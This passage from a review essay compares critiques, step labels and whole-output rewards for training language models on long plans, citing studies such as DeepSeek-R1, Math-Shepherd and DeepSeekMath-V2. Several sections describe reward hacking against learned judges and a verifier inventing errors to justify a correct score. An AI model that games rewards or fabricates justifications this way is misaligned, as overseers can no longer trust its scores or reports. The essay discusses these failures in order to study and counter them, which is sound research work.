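A critique can also produce a separate update for every token, even if it concerns the output as a whole. In the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, the model rereads its own output with the feedback in view. The update for token y_t is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π is the model's probability for the token, x the task, f the feedback and y_{<t} the text so far. If the feedback makes a token less probable, A_t is negative and training discourages that token. In one of their examples, a model has to write a function that returns all numbers up to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Nothing in that sentence says where the fault is, but the negative values appear where the code sets the end of the range. If the feedback lowered a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, for instance,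 A_t would be log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8.

On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, this raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the token values into one number per output, which removed the localization. The averaged version did worse than the full one but still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even without credit assignment within the output.

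The feedback in that experiment was test results and error messages, plus one of the model's own successful solutions when it had one. After 60 training steps, error messages alone brought accuracy to 39.9%, and adding a successful solution brought it to 48.3%. Someone training a model on hospital plans might have no plan known to succeed. The method also needs a model that can work out what the feedback implies, and it did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

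Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested critiques that quote a faulty sentence and give a reason it is wrong. They measured how much the quote and the reason, separately and together, lowered the probability of what the model wrote just after its first error, relative to sound passages in the same solution. On logic puzzles, the two together lowered it by 0.62 standard deviations, the reason alone by 0.47, and the quote alone by 0.16. When a larger model reread the solutions, the full critique lowered it by 0.79, but the quote alone raised it by 0.21. The quote mainly determined where the probabilities changed, and the reason determined whether they moved away from the error.

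Maniparambil and colleagues found that showing a model a correct solution had little effect at the errors. This is the most direct evidence that a marked error needs an explanation, at least when the model turns feedback into updates by rereading. They conclude that finding an error takes a search, which a model does not do when it only assigns probabilities to existing text. Writing a critique makes the model do that search, and in a small training run on 320 puzzles, adding critiques to GRPO raised accuracy on larger, unseen puzzles from 50.9% to 56.4%.

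The form of the critique also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with three signals. Its average accuracy over 12 attempts per test problem was 19.7% after training with GRPO, 30.6% after training in which it reread its work alongside a reference solution, and 35.8% when a step-by-step critique replaced the reference solution. The reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token, including those in correct steps, because its wording differed from the model's. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the training checkpoint that did best on them, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

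Their critic copied the correct steps word for word up to the first error and then wrote a corrected continuation. When the critic only made a remark such as "This step is correct", the model became less likely to repeat the sound steps because it couldn't see their original wording. A human reviewer who comments only on what is wrong could therefore accidentally weaken the rest of a plan. But Hübotter and colleagues found that copying the entire failed attempt pulled the model back towards its mistakes and cut accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%.

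These formats suit derivations better than plans. If the critic places the log conflict at step 9, Kara and Ersoy's format copies step 2 as correct, and training reinforces the 7-day deletion. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the model rewrite its output from the last error onwards, which would also leave step 2 unchanged. Either format could repair the plan by shortening the promised rollback, but not by keeping the logs longer. Naming both steps in the critique doesn't help if the training method accepts only one location.

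### Critiques of research plans

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, come closest to testing critiques on long, complex plans. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan experiments in AI alignment research. For each task, the model received a research proposal and had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to specify models, data and measurements in enough detail that someone could carry it out without making further design decisions. It also had to fit into about a week of one person's work and a budget of $30,000 a month. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing.

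Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for a human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each plan's strengths, weaknesses and omissions, then scored the plan from 0 to 100, with 50 representing the work of a median alignment researcher. Each critique covered the whole plan but could discuss any part of it.

In the methods described so far, the model that writes the output learns from the critique more or less directly. Ye and Benton used critiques to train a grader instead. A copy of Haiku 4.5 served as the reward model, which read each new plan and gave it one score, and GRPO trained the planner on those scores. In their most successful version, training went as follows:

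1. The expert critiques and scores a first batch of plans, and fine-tuning teaches the grader to reproduce the expert's comments and scores.
2. The planner trains against the grader for a few hundred steps.
3. Training stops, and the expert critiques fresh plans from the improved planner.
4. The grader trains on the new critiques, and the planner continues from where it stopped.

The fresh critiques guard against over-optimization, because a grader that has seen only early plans may misjudge the later ones.

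To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained the planner directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's average score by 18 points, which they took as the most that training could achieve. The performance gap recovered is the share of that gain that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}$$

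A method that recovers half the gap therefore adds about 9 points. In the same comparison on 1,000-word short stories, with Qwen3-8B as the writer and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, direct training added 39 points.

| Use of the expert | Research plans: gap recovered | Short stories: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only to detect when training should stop; the grader follows the expert's instructions but learns nothing from it | 39% | 8% |
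| Critiques used to improve the writer's instructions, with no training | 25% | none |
| Critiques turned into a rubric for the grader | about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on critiques and scores | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer |

For plans, a rubric distilled from the critiques did no better than an untrained grader, but fine-tuning on the critiques closed the entire gap. Of the two fine-tuning set-ups that succeeded, the one that used less data began with 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 after every 250 steps. Few human experts could supply that many, though an AI expert can.

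In one version of the story experiments, the grader received the expert's written feedback on a story but not the expert's score, and then wrote its own assessment. Ye and Benton discarded assessments that mentioned the feedback and trained the grader to produce the rest without it. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the grader also received the expert's score and the reasoning behind it. Written feedback may therefore be just as useful when the expert doesn't give a score.

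A grader trained only to predict the expert's scores did much worse than one trained only on the expert's written feedback. It led to over-optimization within 200 steps after every update, even though it had started from 20,000 graded stories and the feedback-trained grader from 3,000. However, the feedback-trained grader also wrote out an assessment before scoring, while the other produced a number directly. Reasoning before scoring may therefore explain part of the difference, regardless of what the grader learned from the expert. Ye and Benton report this comparison for stories, not for plans.

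The result has several other limits. The expert was a model, Claude Opus 4.5, which supplied both the critiques and the final scores, so the study shows that the plans came to score higher with that model. Nobody ran the planned experiments to see whether they worked. Ye and Benton used only two tasks and two sets of models, with one or two training runs per method, although they consider the variation between runs small compared with the differences between methods. They did not compare critiques with marks on passages. The planner still learned from one score per plan, so the study supports using critiques to train a judge of whole plans. It leaves open whether telling the planner which step was wrong would have worked better.

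### When the critique is wrong

A critique can also mislead. *Critique-RL* (2025), a study of training models to write critiques, describes a case in which a poor suggestion led to an incorrect revision. The study also examined 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and rated 93.3% of them high quality. That sample leaves out every critique that failed, so it cannot show how often poor suggestions lead to incorrect revisions.

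Models can nevertheless learn from critiques that are often poor. In the test on persistently failed questions, Zhang and colleagues judged only 60% of the step-by-step critiques valid. Maniparambil and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model criticize its own wrong solutions. Its critiques quoted text within five sentences of a real error for only about 20% of those solutions, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2. One of the small model's critiques lists five "errors" and then calls each one correct. In their training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, self-written critiques still improved an existing self-distillation method by 2.6 points, while critiques from the stronger GPT-5-mini improved it by 3.9.

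These results depend on safeguards. Critique-GRPO scores each revision before the model trains on it, so a revision that follows bad advice to a wrong answer gets a low reward. Maniparambil and colleagues gave every critic the correct solution and asked for critiques only of answers already known to be wrong. Without such help, models are much less reliable critics of their own work. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction degrades when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. For example, a model that mistakenly assumes the hospital's backup command saves the bookings will approve step 4 even after rereading the plan carefully.

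Some evidence also suggests that the content of a critique may not matter. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), as cited by Maniparambil and colleagues, found that repeated prompting helped GPT-4 with graph colouring whatever the critique said. In this puzzle, connected points must have different colours. The study involved no training, so it is weak evidence about the methods above, but it is a good reason to include a control like Song and colleagues' bare "correct" or "incorrect" in any test on plans.

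Even an accurate critique can teach things that the reviewer never intended. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) studied a model that generates images from descriptions, where a critic repaired errors by rewriting the description. The critic also added unrequested scenery, and the model learned to add it habitually. Similarly, if a reviewer of plans tends to suggest extra meetings, a model trained on those critiques could learn to add them too.

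All of this is harder to detect in plans because they rarely come with an answer key. Suppose a reviewer wrongly tells the hospital that it need not copy cancelled bookings. The model could write a tidy revision that leaves them out, and a grader with no rehearsal to check against might approve it. Ye and Benton's method has the same weakness. Their grader learns the expert's mistakes along with its good judgment, and because the same expert gives the final scores, those mistakes would be counted as improvements.

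## The case for judging only the whole

Marks and critiques both depend on someone finding the fault, but a test of the whole plan does not. Suppose the hospital rehearses its move on a copy of the data, and rolling back after 20 simulated days loses bookings. The plan fails the test even if nobody has noticed that steps 2 and 9 conflict.

### A plan succeeds or fails as a unit

The hospital wants a working booking system, and ten sensible steps don't help if together they lose bookings. The result of carrying out the plan reflects every interaction that affected it, even those no one can identify. It also reflects missing steps, which a reviewer who labels the existing steps cannot record.

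An outcome reward also leaves the choice of repair open. A plan can pass a rehearsal of its promised rollback either by keeping the logs for 30 days or by promising a rollback for only 7. A reviewer who marks the 30-day promise in step 9 as wrong discourages it, although the hospital might prefer to keep the promise and store more logs.

Reviewers also do not need to know how to do the task well. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of computer chip layout, where developers can train a system using measures such as power consumption and area, but would need detailed expert knowledge to judge each design decision. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) applies the same principle to office work. A judge scores the finished files against a rubric and reference files, and failed tool calls carry no penalty, so that training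 does not favour particular tools.

The obvious drawback of judging only the whole is poor credit assignment, which *Dr.Credit* (2026) also describes for agents that research open-ended questions. Defenders of whole-output judgments can reply that this problem matters less when there are many judgments to train on.

### Cheap verdicts in school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version of the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. They gave the other version five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem, and over several rounds trained it on those that reached the right answer. Imitation required hundreds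 of tokens of human-written text per question, while the outcome method required only the answer, which is one to four tokens long.

In the test, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or the one an outcome reward model chose. Human raters then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with flawed reasoning (%) |
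|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewarding right answers | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Rewarding high scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

The two methods produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but rewarding only the answer produced more right answers with flawed reasoning. In one of these, the model works out how many face masks someone uses in two days, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and still gets the correct answer of 12. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. Counting only errors that both raters saw would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting every error that either saw would raise it to 31.7%.

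The last row best supports the case against step labels. The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its judgments of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a wrong step is easier for a model than computing the answer. When they rewarded the solver for high scores from this reward model, flawed reasoning fell to 5.5% without any human step labels. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

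*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a small study, found a different pattern. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on the same problems, solved 63.7% of the test problems when the reward was the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, and 53.8% when the reward depended only on the final answer. On a sample of 45 questions, however, only 22% of the solutions were logically coherent after training on steps, compared with 40% after training on answers. Both rewards entered training as one number per solution, so the experiment compares what the score measured and gives little evidence about where in a solution to apply the reward. The step-based reward also needed a reference solution for every problem, which a hospital planning a new migration would not have.

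### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

The most influential use of outcome rewards was the training of R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training it by GRPO, with rewards only for correct answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million automatically graded solutions, which is about 70 times the number in PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels.

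DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

1. It is hard to define what counts as one small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the training.

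DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged their benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It described these attempts without giving figures, and said the failures do not prove that the approach cannot work.

The first two reasons are about steps, but the third applies to any learned judge. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, whether they scored steps or whole outputs. Its success is therefore evidence for checking answers with fixed rules, and much weaker evidence for whole-output scores from a person or from a model trained to imitate one.

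*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another reason, which DeepSeek did not list. R1-Zero learned to stop mid-solution, reconsider and correct itself, and the guide argues that rewarding every step would have prevented this. An outcome reward does not penalize a mistake that the model later repairs. This advantage applies to the reasoning a model does before it writes a plan. Staff carry out each step of the finished plan as written, so a bad backup command in step 4 does damage unless a later step catches it.

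### How far outcome rewards have gone

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning for reasoning works best where the reward can be verified, and discusses mathematics, code, science and computer networks. The check can be imperfect, as long as it is reliable enough that a higher reward means better work. In the SWE-MILE software experiments, training on test results alone improved the agent, although adding rewards for intermediate progress improved it further.

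Mathematics now shows how far AI can go when a machine can check the result. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), so no team of reviewers could have labelled the proof's steps by hand.

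The proof doesn't show which training signal gave Claude this ability. A proof checker is also an unusual judge, because it accepts the whole only if every line follows from what came before, so a pass in effect approves each step. But a rehearsal of the hospital's plan can succeed even if some of its steps are wrong.

Outcome rewards have made less headway on long tasks without such checks. *ARISE-RL* (2026) describes reward signals as often brittle and unstable on open-ended tasks such as travel planning and deep research. Agent developers also add feedback on individual actions. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) trained a small agent model with the outcome reward and rubric scores for each turn, and limited this stage of training to relatively easy tasks that took few turns. Harder and longer tasks made training less stable and brought smaller gains.

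### Step labels from repeated continuation

Outcome checks can also produce step labels without anyone reading the steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after a given step, had a model continue it N times, and counted how many continuations reached the known answer a*. If a_j is the answer of continuation j, the soft label of the step is

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

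The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Suppose a four-step solution has a mistake in step 3, and a model continues it eight times from each point:

| Solution cut off after | Continuations with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

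The sudden drop to 0 places the first mistake in step 3. On 160 steps that people had also checked, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues used labels of this kind, which require no human judgment beyond an answer key, to train a process reward model. They then used it to reward Mistral-7B after every step, which raised that model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, the harder competition problems. An outcome reward model raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards added a further 2.3 and 1.7 points, a little over a third of each total gain.

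These labels measure the chance of eventual success, not correctness, so they can err in both directions, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes. A wrong step passes if the model corrects it later, and a correct step fails if the model makes a mistake afterwards. For example, if a correct but difficult step leaves a 20% chance of success, there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

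Sampling more continuations makes that error rarer but causes more wrong steps to be labeled correct. If a model has a 5% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one continuation succeeds 19% of the time with four attempts and 34% with eight. This may be why Wang, Li and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate beyond four continuations. Soft labels avoid this problem but are noisy when based on few attempts, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that repeating the procedure could give a different count.

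In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team trained process reward models on different kinds of labels. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. Continuation labels on 860,000 solutions gave an F1 of 40.1. An AI judge's labels on the same solutions gave 46.5, and human labels on only 264,000 solutions gave 56.5. On the hardest problems, human labels gave 44.3 and continuation labels gave 19.8.

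When the same reward models had to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, with 65.9% for continuation and 64.9% for human labels. That test counts only final answers, and many solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step. A reward model that predicts success can therefore score well on it while being poor at finding errors. Keeping only solutions where the AI judge and the continuations agreed on the error's location discarded about 60% of the data, but clearly improved error-finding over continuation alone.

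The method also takes a lot of computation, which *SCAN* (2025) lists alongside noise as one of its main problems. Running eight continuations from each of 50 steps takes 400 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using binary search, testing the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the first error, and so on. For 50 steps, six rounds are enough, which takes 48 continuations.

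### A judge trained only on outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) presents TIPS, a method that needs no continuations. TIPS trains a language model to judge solutions. The judge reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing, labels every step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Nothing checks the step labels during training, but GRPO reinforces everything the judge wrote before a correct prediction, including the labels. If checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training should encourage it.

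A judge based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong. Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3. TIPS raised the score of a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 63.8 to 77.7, while training that model on labels from continuation gave 61.7.

Two controls help explain the gain. When the judge had to give its labels without reasoning first, training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9. When Fan and colleagues trained the same model to solve problems instead of judging solutions, its score on ProcessBench fell slightly, to 62.8. Two annotators examined 60 of the judge's verdicts. The judge found the first error in 47 cases and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

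Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning Z reveals about the true step labels Y:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

R is what the judge has worked out from reading the solution, before it starts to reason, and D is the true outcome. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about D given R. The second depends on P_e, the judge's error rate after reasoning, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if the judge knew every true step label. If both outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit), the judge errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the step labels determine the outcome (0 bits), the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the step labels leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty instead, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

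Even a positive bound doesn't guarantee that the judge finds the right step. A judge that detected only that the answer was wrong could satisfy the inequality, because a wrong answer implies that some step was wrong. Something like this happened with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its score for finding errors peaked early and then declined. The evidence that TIPS locates errors therefore comes from the ProcessBench results, not the theorem.

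The gains were smaller for agents that use tools. On AgentProcessBench, the share of runs in which the judge found the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the better model. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to runs that fail through missing actions, insufficient evidence or fruitless exploration, and so have no clearly invalid step. A long plan can fail in the same way, so the agent results are probably a better guide to plans than the mathematics results.

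### When the verdict is an impression

All of these successes used a measured result, such as a matching answer or a passed test. If the hospital has no copy of its systems to rehearse on, someone has to judge the plan by reading it. Training uses a single number in either case, but the arguments for whole-output judgments do not apply equally to both. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

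Unlike a reader's impression, a measured result reflects interactions that nobody noticed. A manager who misses the log conflict may give the plan 9 out of 10, and training then reinforces the conflict. But an experienced reader may sense that a plan is too fragile without being able to pick out a faulty step, and a score based on that impression can record the doubt when a mark can't.

Impressions also depend on things that have no effect on the result. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the data show 78%. An AI judge assessing the whole report can pass it, because such verdicts depend on presentation and on the order in which the judge sees the options. *Reward Engine* proposes recomputing each criterion from the files and recording the expected and observed values. This makes the verdict more reliable by dividing it into local checks.

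The hospital could instead carry out the plan and see what happens, but real results can mislead too. The log conflict does harm only if a serious fault appears after day 7. If the chance of that is 5%, 19 out of 20 hospitals that followed the flawed plan would report success. A rehearsal can create the rare case, but only if its designers think to test a late rollback.

The argument that whole-output judgments are easy to collect is also weaker here, because a person has to read the whole plan to judge it, and a learned judge that replaces the person can be exploited. In the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*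 (2026) similarly uses answer checks for mathematics, test runs for code, and a learned preference model for search tasks, all in one system.

Recovering step labels is even harder. Eight continuations from each step of the hospital plan would produce 80 complete plans, which would take a reviewer 40 hours to judge at half an hour each. TIPS would need only one verdict per plan, but it rewards the judge for agreeing with that verdict. If the reviewers had overlooked the log conflict and approved the plan, a judge that noticed the conflict and predicted failure would get no reward.

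## The case for combining local marks with a judgment of the whole

If the hospital rehearses its plan and the plan fails, the result reflects every flaw the rehearsal exposed but doesn't identify the faulty backup command in step 4, which a database administrator could mark in seconds. Advocates of a combined signal would have reviewers mark the flaws that can be traced to a specific step and use a separate check for how the parts fit together. Training then has to combine the two kinds of judgment, and existing systems do this in quite different ways.

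### A verifier that has to justify its score

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where no answer key can confirm the reasoning. Another language model, the verifier, reads a complete proof, lists the issues it finds, and then scores the whole proof 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs on the same scale. During training, the verifier earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

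This reward did not depend on the list of issues. The verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0, justify the score with errors that it had made up, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and used the grades to train a second checker, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

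$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

With the second check, an invented issue reduces the verifier's reward even if its score for the proof is right. This made the local findings more trustworthy. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores for whole proofs stayed the same.

The model that writes proofs learns from both checks. It writes a proof and then reviews it, ending with a score for its own work. Its reward is

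$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the model's own score matches the verifier's and the issues in its review are real. The table gives the largest possible reward in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
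| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best.

The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results required a large search. The model kept a pool of proofs, with 64 reviews of each, and rewrote the highest-scoring ones using reviews that had found faults. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. The search used the whole-proof scores to choose which proofs to keep and the listed issues to guide the revisions.

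Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on proof scores alone, so it is unclear how much the listed issues contributed. Proofs also suit this design better than plans do. A proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it, while a plan can fail because of a fact about the hospital that the plan doesn't mention.

### Rubrics for research plans

Goel and colleagues applied a combined signal to research plans. One language model extracted a research goal, 15 candidate criteria and a reference solution from a published paper, and a second model cut the criteria to ten. One goal asks for a system that improves the documentation of software tools for AI models, and its criteria include that the system run without manual work and determine when to stop revising. Human experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan.

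Some of these criteria, such as the demand for full automation, describe the whole plan. However, only one of the grader's seven general guidelines concerns consistency with the rest of the plan. The others concern completeness, detail, overlooked flaws, justification, cost and ethics. A criterion counts only if the grader finds no violation, so a contradiction can cancel credit for an otherwise excellent passage. But it cancels only the criteria it affects, so a fatal conflict that affects one criterion in ten removes a tenth of the reward.

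Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared a model's plans from before and after training, with three experts for each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. It did best on meeting the stated requirements (77%) and also won on soundness (73%). But it won only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility, which the experts judged by whether a plan avoided unnecessary steps and complexity. Goel and colleagues blame a grader that was poor at judging cost and effort. The structure of the reward probably contributed, because each added detail can help satisfy a criterion, while the burden of too much detail is visible only in the plan as a whole. Consistency with the rest of the plan improved only slightly during training.

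In a test with a smaller model, training with both the rubric's specific criteria and its general guidelines worked better than training with either alone. An AI judge found that the resulting plans satisfied 29.7% of criteria with both, 20.9% with the guidelines alone, and 19.8% with the specific criteria alone.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that 31% of the criteria in the machine-learning part of this dataset could be inferred from the research goal, so a plan could earn credit by restating the goal. They wrote the goal from a paper's aims and background and based the criteria on its methods and experiments, which cut the share to 3.7%. They also used each rubric twice. First, they trained the model token by token with guidance from a copy of itself that could see the rubric. Then they used GRPO to reward the finished plan, weighting the specific criteria at 0.7 and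 the general ones at 0.3. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 35.8 with the first stage alone, to 35.9 with the second alone, and to 38.6 with both. The gains from detailed guidance and from a verdict on the finished plan seem to add up here, although again only an AI judge did the scoring.

### Checking the whole plan first

*DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of check without weighting them. Its agent, built for the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, searches for flights, trains, hotels and sights and then writes an itinerary. One AI verifier reads the whole itinerary and judges whether it is feasible in time and space and meets the traveller's requirements. If the itinerary fails, the reward is 0. If it passes, a second verifier compares it with the result of each search, which can expose an invented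 train or a wrong price. The reward is 1 only if every comparison succeeds.

Ning and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter versions without one verifier or the other. The table shows the percentage of itineraries that passed.

| Verifiers used in training | Human evaluation | Hard requests, no personal constraints (AI judge) | Hard requests, personal constraints (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
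| Both | 70 | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Only the comparison with each search | 66 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| Only the whole-itinerary check | 58 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

In the human evaluation, removing the local check lowered the result by twelve points, and removing the whole-itinerary check lowered it by four, a drop small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 200 itineraries. The AI judge was the same system that had supplied the training reward, so its figures favour the full version. The local check may also matter more here than it would for other plans, because invented facts were a serious problem for this agent. Before reinforcement learning, up to half of its itineraries contained factual errors.

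### How well AI judges compare whole runs

A separate check of the whole is only as good as the judge performing it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests AI judges on complete runs by agents that use tools. Each of its 1,171 items shows two runs at the same task, and the judge has to pick the better one. Many of the worse runs contain mistakes the agents made on their own. Others are good runs that the researchers damaged on purpose, for instance by dropping a constraint or changing a budget figure.

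The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On hard multi-turn planning tasks, Qwen-Plus scored 69% and GPT-5 only 46%. Accuracy fell sharply on very long inputs, and above 32,000 tokens several judges did worse than chance. Two people judging the planning pairs agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71), so the task was not hopelessly subjective. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

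When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often preferred a run that carried out the original request well. Each action in such a run can look competent by itself, and the flaw appears only when the judge compares the actions with the later message. Most planning failures were less serious, however. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute 54% of the rejected planning runs to redundant tool calls, so the accuracy figures are only indirect evidence about conflicts like the one between the hospital's steps 2 and 9.

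### The cost of checking how the parts fit

A reviewer could compare the steps systematically instead of forming one impression of the whole, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. A plan with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 20 steps make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At 30 seconds each, the pairs would take about an hour and a half and the triples nine and a half hours. Fifty steps make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

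Software engineers face the same problem when they verify programs with many components, and one of their methods is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component comes with a statement of what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For two components, M₁ and M₂, the simplest rule is

$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G \rangle}$$

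In the top line, M₁ guarantees G whenever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A without assuming anything, so together they guarantee G. An engineer can check each component against its own statement without studying the inside of the other.

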